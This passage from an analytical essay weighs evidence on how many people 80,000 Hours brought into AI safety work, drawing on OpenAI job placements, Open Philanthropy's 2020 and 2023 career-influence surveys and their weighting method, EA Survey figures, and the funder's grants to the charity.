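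Critics then asked how the charity could tell a real safety job from ordinary product work with a safety label. One commenter was only 55% confident that a typical "safety" role at OpenAI had much to do with existential safety, and gave it about a 25% chance of doing more good than harm. Another replied that OpenAI had recently published research that was obviously an attempt at AI safety, and that people hired for such work had rarely ended up doing something else against their will. This is a good reason to think that at least some of the jobs are real safety work. Whether they do more good than harm still depends on how much safety research also helps the company build and sell more powerful models.

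The second question matters less for a headcount. A count of people paid to reduce catastrophic risks from AI should include safety researchers at OpenAI, even if critics are right that the company as a whole makes things worse. It should leave out people in general engineering or lobbying roles. Placements from before mid-2024 are more likely to include such people, because the board listed a broader range of jobs at these companies then. 80,000 Hours says on the job board's page about OpenAI that it is confident in recommending only safety and security roles there.

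OpenAI is far better known than a small research group such as Redwood, so a placement there is weaker evidence that the job board made the difference. A commenter in the 2024 debate thought that anyone capable of improving safety from inside OpenAI would not need 80,000 Hours to tell them about the company. That goes too far, since a listing might draw attention to a particular team or persuade someone who was hesitating.

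## What do surveys and its main funder's evaluations show?

Job board and headhunting records show where people found work, but not why they wanted to work on AI safety. People can explain that in surveys. In a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, the charity's main funder, 20% of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the four most important influences on their careers. This is the most useful figure, but it covers everyone surveyed, not only those in AI safety.

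Much more is public about an earlier survey, which Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020 to help decide which community-building projects to fund. Eli Rose, a programme associate, carried it out with Claire Zabel, who led the funder's grantmaking in this area. Rose published part of the results in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021).

### Who took part in 2020?

Rose and Zabel wanted to hear from people who did, or were interested in, "longtermist priority work". This was their term for the work that Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff, who try to protect the long-term future, most wanted done. In practice it mainly meant reducing risks from AI, improving biosecurity, and building up effective altruism and related communities.

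Rose and Zabel asked well-connected advisers in these fields to recommend people with especially promising careers. The rough test was whether an adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being barred from the field. Rose and Zabel also looked for people whose careers had come to seem much more valuable since mid-2017. They invited 242 people, offering each $200 to take part, and 217 completed the questionnaire, which Rose thought typically took about three hours.

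Rose sorted the respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to do. Three groups were for AI: technical work, policy, and a miscellaneous group that included forecasters and some staff at AI labs. The boundaries were rough, because about 15% of respondents had clear interests in two or more causes and many were young and undecided. The published rankings of influences combine all the groups, so they cannot show whether 80,000 Hours mattered more to AI researchers than to people in biosecurity.

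### How did Rose measure influence?

Rose began with open questions. Respondents thought back over their lives since they became teenagers and listed whatever had increased the good they could expect to do, compared with siblings, classmates or others of similar ability and background. They then chose the four most important factors. Later they saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms, such as local groups and online forums, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Rose calculated four measures from the answers:

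- **Top factors:** an influence's share of the 867 factors that respondents chose as their most important.
- **Mentions:** the share of respondents who brought the influence up anywhere in their answers to the open questions.
- **Impact points:** its share of the points from the ratings of the 34 listed influences.
- **Top influences:** its share of the choices when respondents picked the three listed influences that had helped them most.

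An influence got 1 impact point from each respondent it had slightly helped, 3 from each it had helped and 10 from each it had helped a lot. Hindrance counted for the same number of negative points. Respondents could give the highest rating to at most three influences. If someone gave an influence two ratings, Rose averaged them, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" together came to 1 point.

Rose also calculated a weighted version of each measure. Open Philanthropy's advisers gave each respondent a private weight, their best guess at the expected altruistic value of that person's career. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one with a weight of 100. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger. To get an influence's weighted share of impact points, Rose multiplied each respondent's rating of it by their weight, added up the results, and divided by the total for all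 influences.

Weighting can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, three people rate a careers website and a research institute:

| Respondent | Weight | Website: points | Institute: points | Website: weighted | Institute: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Cleo | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **21** | **5** | **300** | **320** |

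The website helped two of the three people a lot and has four times as many unweighted points as the institute, but the institute scores higher after weighting because it did more for Ada. Similarly, OpenAI scored much better on the weighted measures because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

Rose preferred the weighted measures for estimating effects on the world. The unweighted measures are better for estimating how many people 80,000 Hours brought into a field, because they count each person once.

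### Where did 80,000 Hours rank?

Rose judged that seven influences had been the most important across several measures, but did not rank them. They were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer.

80,000 Hours reports that, on the weighted measures, it tied for first place in mentions, came fourth in top factors, and came second when respondents rated influences on a list. Open Philanthropy, which came first or second on both measures that used the list, was probably the only influence rated higher. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's position, because it ran the survey, knew who had written each response, and funded many of the other organisations. Without it, 80,000 Hours would probably have come first in those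 ratings.

Fourth place may slightly understate 80,000 Hours' role, because when someone named its advising as a top factor, Rose usually split the credit equally between 80,000 Hours and the individual adviser. The numbers behind this measure were also small. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Future of Humanity Institute came third, fourth and fifth on the unweighted version, although each was named by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents.

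Even the top-ranked of the 34 influences received at most 10% of the impact points, about three times the average share of about 3%. The highest-scoring influences received about 40 times as many points as the lowest. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had more than 100 times the impact of the others.

These measures don't show that 80,000 Hours influenced fewer than 10% of respondents. Three of the four divide up credit, and most people credited several things. If everyone listed four top factors and one person in five included 80,000 Hours, it would get only 5% of the listings. The fourth measure, mentions, counts people, but it counts a passing remark as much as a career-changing conversation.

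### How reliable are the 2020 results?

The survey's main weakness as evidence of the charity's role in AI safety is how Rose and Zabel found respondents. The advisers recommended people they knew, and some of the advisers worked at organisations on the list. A machine learning researcher who turned to safety in an ordinary university department was less likely to receive an invitation than someone who came through effective altruism. Respondents were also much more engaged with effective altruism than participants in the movement's general survey. 80,000 Hours therefore probably had more influence on this group than on the AI safety workforce as a whole.

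Almost everyone in the survey was a success story, so it misses people who started towards longtermist work and gave up, and those whom 80,000 Hours or the wider community put off entirely. This gap matters less for counting who entered a field than for judging whether 80,000 Hours did more good than harm. But if the charity's approach drove some people away from AI safety, its net contribution would be smaller than the survey implies.

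The results are also old. Rose thought most of the recorded influence dated from 2015 to 2018, partly because people needed a few years to become known to the advisers. The field has grown so much since the survey that most people now in AI safety probably entered it afterward.

Respondents' answers varied with how Rose asked the questions. Local groups ranked first or tied for first on the open questions, but fourth or seventh when respondents used the list. Open Philanthropy went from 13th or 15th on the open questions to first or second with the list. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named an organisation, written work or discussion platform as a top factor, but later chose one they had not named over it.

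Rose was more suspicious of the answers that used the list, because someone asked whether an organisation helped them may unconsciously answer based on whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of something important they had forgotten. 80,000 Hours ranked highly both with and without the list.

None of this establishes how many people would be in AI safety without the charity. Rose asked whether some other event would have had a similar effect, but the four measures were not reduced to reflect the answers. The measures also concern how much good respondents expected to do, so the survey is better evidence that the charity helped people than that it recruited them.

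### The 2023 survey

The 2023 survey gives a clearer idea of how many people credit 80,000 Hours. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a member of the funder's staff, respondents listed the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path, without seeing any suggestions. A quarter named university groups, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's team was supporting.

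These are shares of people, so they are easier to interpret than impact points. One respondent in five thought 80,000 Hours important enough to list alongside family, friends and their own character. But the groups overlap, because the same person could name a university group, a conference and 80,000 Hours. Some of the 20% would presumably have taken a similar path anyway. Other respondents may have left out an article that first interested them in the field because later influences seemed more important.

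80,000 Hours says this survey was larger than the one in 2020 and has no public version. The funder told 80,000 Hours that the charity had positively influenced the careers of a similar proportion of respondents in 2020–2022. This suggests that its influence did not fade after its strong results in 2017, although "positively influenced" is a looser standard than being among someone's top four influences. Without a full report, outsiders cannot tell whether the funder again relied on advisers' recommendations or how many respondents worked on AI.

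### The wider effective altruism community

The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers a much broader group than Open Philanthropy's survey, and about ten times as many people took it in 2020. 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said the charity was important for getting them involved in effective altruism, more than named any other factor. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% named 80,000 Hours, second only to personal connections. The charity reported similar figures for 2022, at 58% and 31%.

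Neither question is about AI. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, the four most common answers to the question about positive impact were personal contact with people in effective altruism, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups. GiveWell recommends charities that mostly work on health in poor countries, so its popularity shows that many respondents had interests far from AI safety. Respondents may also be donors or students with no job in any of the movement's causes. And the survey misses AI safety staff who have nothing to do with effective altruism, whom 80,000 Hours has probably influenced less.

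The share of people crediting 80,000 Hours falls as the questions become more demanding. 59% said it helped them join the movement, 34% said it had a large influence on their impact, and 20% named it, unprompted, among the top four influences on their careers. The respondents differed, so the wording can't explain the whole decline. Still, 59% would be a very poor estimate of the share of AI safety workers whom 80,000 Hours recruited, and 20% is the best starting point of the three.

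### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy lists 13 grants to 80,000 Hours between 2017 and 2025, worth about $39.4 million in total:

| Year | General support | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.13 million | – |
| 2018 | $0.51 million | – |
| 2019 | $4.80 million | – |
| 2020 | $3.46 million | – |
| 2022 | $1.25 million | $3.00 million |
| 2023 | $11.03 million | $4.89 million |
| 2024 | $6.60 million | – |
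| 2025 | – | $2.70 million |

The total may be slightly too high, because Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* (2020) puts that year's grant at $2.89 million. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, so another donor may have covered the rest of this one.

The most detailed public assessment accompanied the first grant. By the end of November 2016, 80,000 Hours had claimed about 1,500 of its impact-adjusted (IASPC) points. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy (2017), spot-checked the charity's documents on the underlying plan changes and discussed its methods with its chief executive. He was fairly confident that at least half of the points represented something meaningful and valuable.

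Beckstead thought a significant portion came from people who would have made similar changes at about the same time because of other parts of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy found some of the charity's documents "salesy" and thought they gave the charity too much credit. Many of the biggest successes had come from personal networking, and the funder doubted that this could expand. It still expected the grant to be good value. Ajeya Cotra's later follow-up had similar findings.

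Open Philanthropy also forecast a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 points in 2017 and a 33% chance that it would claim at least 2,400. The total it claimed fell between those two figures. Because the forecasts were about what 80,000 Hours would claim, the result doesn't show whether the claims were accurate.

The size of a grant is a poor guide to what the funder thought of the charity's results. The 2018 grant was less than half the size of the first because Open Philanthropy had agreed to cap it at the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors. In 2020, Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the judgements of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support. It made that grant in February, months before the survey began, so the survey cannot have influenced it. The same committee later helped assign the private weights to survey respondents, so the weighted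 results are not fully independent of the people who had decided the size of the 2020 grant.

About three-quarters of the money came in 2022 or later, when the survey results were available but the public explanations had become much shorter. Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — General Support (October 2023)* (2023) describes the charity's activities and places the grant within the funder's work on global catastrophic risks, but doesn't assess any results. Rose called the survey one of many types of evidence that Open Philanthropy considers. In *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Zabel worried about favouring projects that came with impressive numbers. The survey probably helped the case for funding 80,000 Hours, but no public evidence shows how much.

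Open Philanthropy, the main funder, has seen evidence that the public has not. Rose left some survey results out of the public report, partly to protect respondents' privacy and partly to avoid ranking organisations openly. Todd sent a private version of the charity's 2020 review to a couple of its biggest donors and released an edited version six months later. Open Philanthropy's staff could check more of the charity's claims than outsiders can, so the funder's continued support is some evidence that 80,000 Hours was effective. But they were judging the value of the careers 80,000 Hours influenced, and a grant could look worthwhile to them if it helped a few exceptional people, even if it brought very few others into AI safety.
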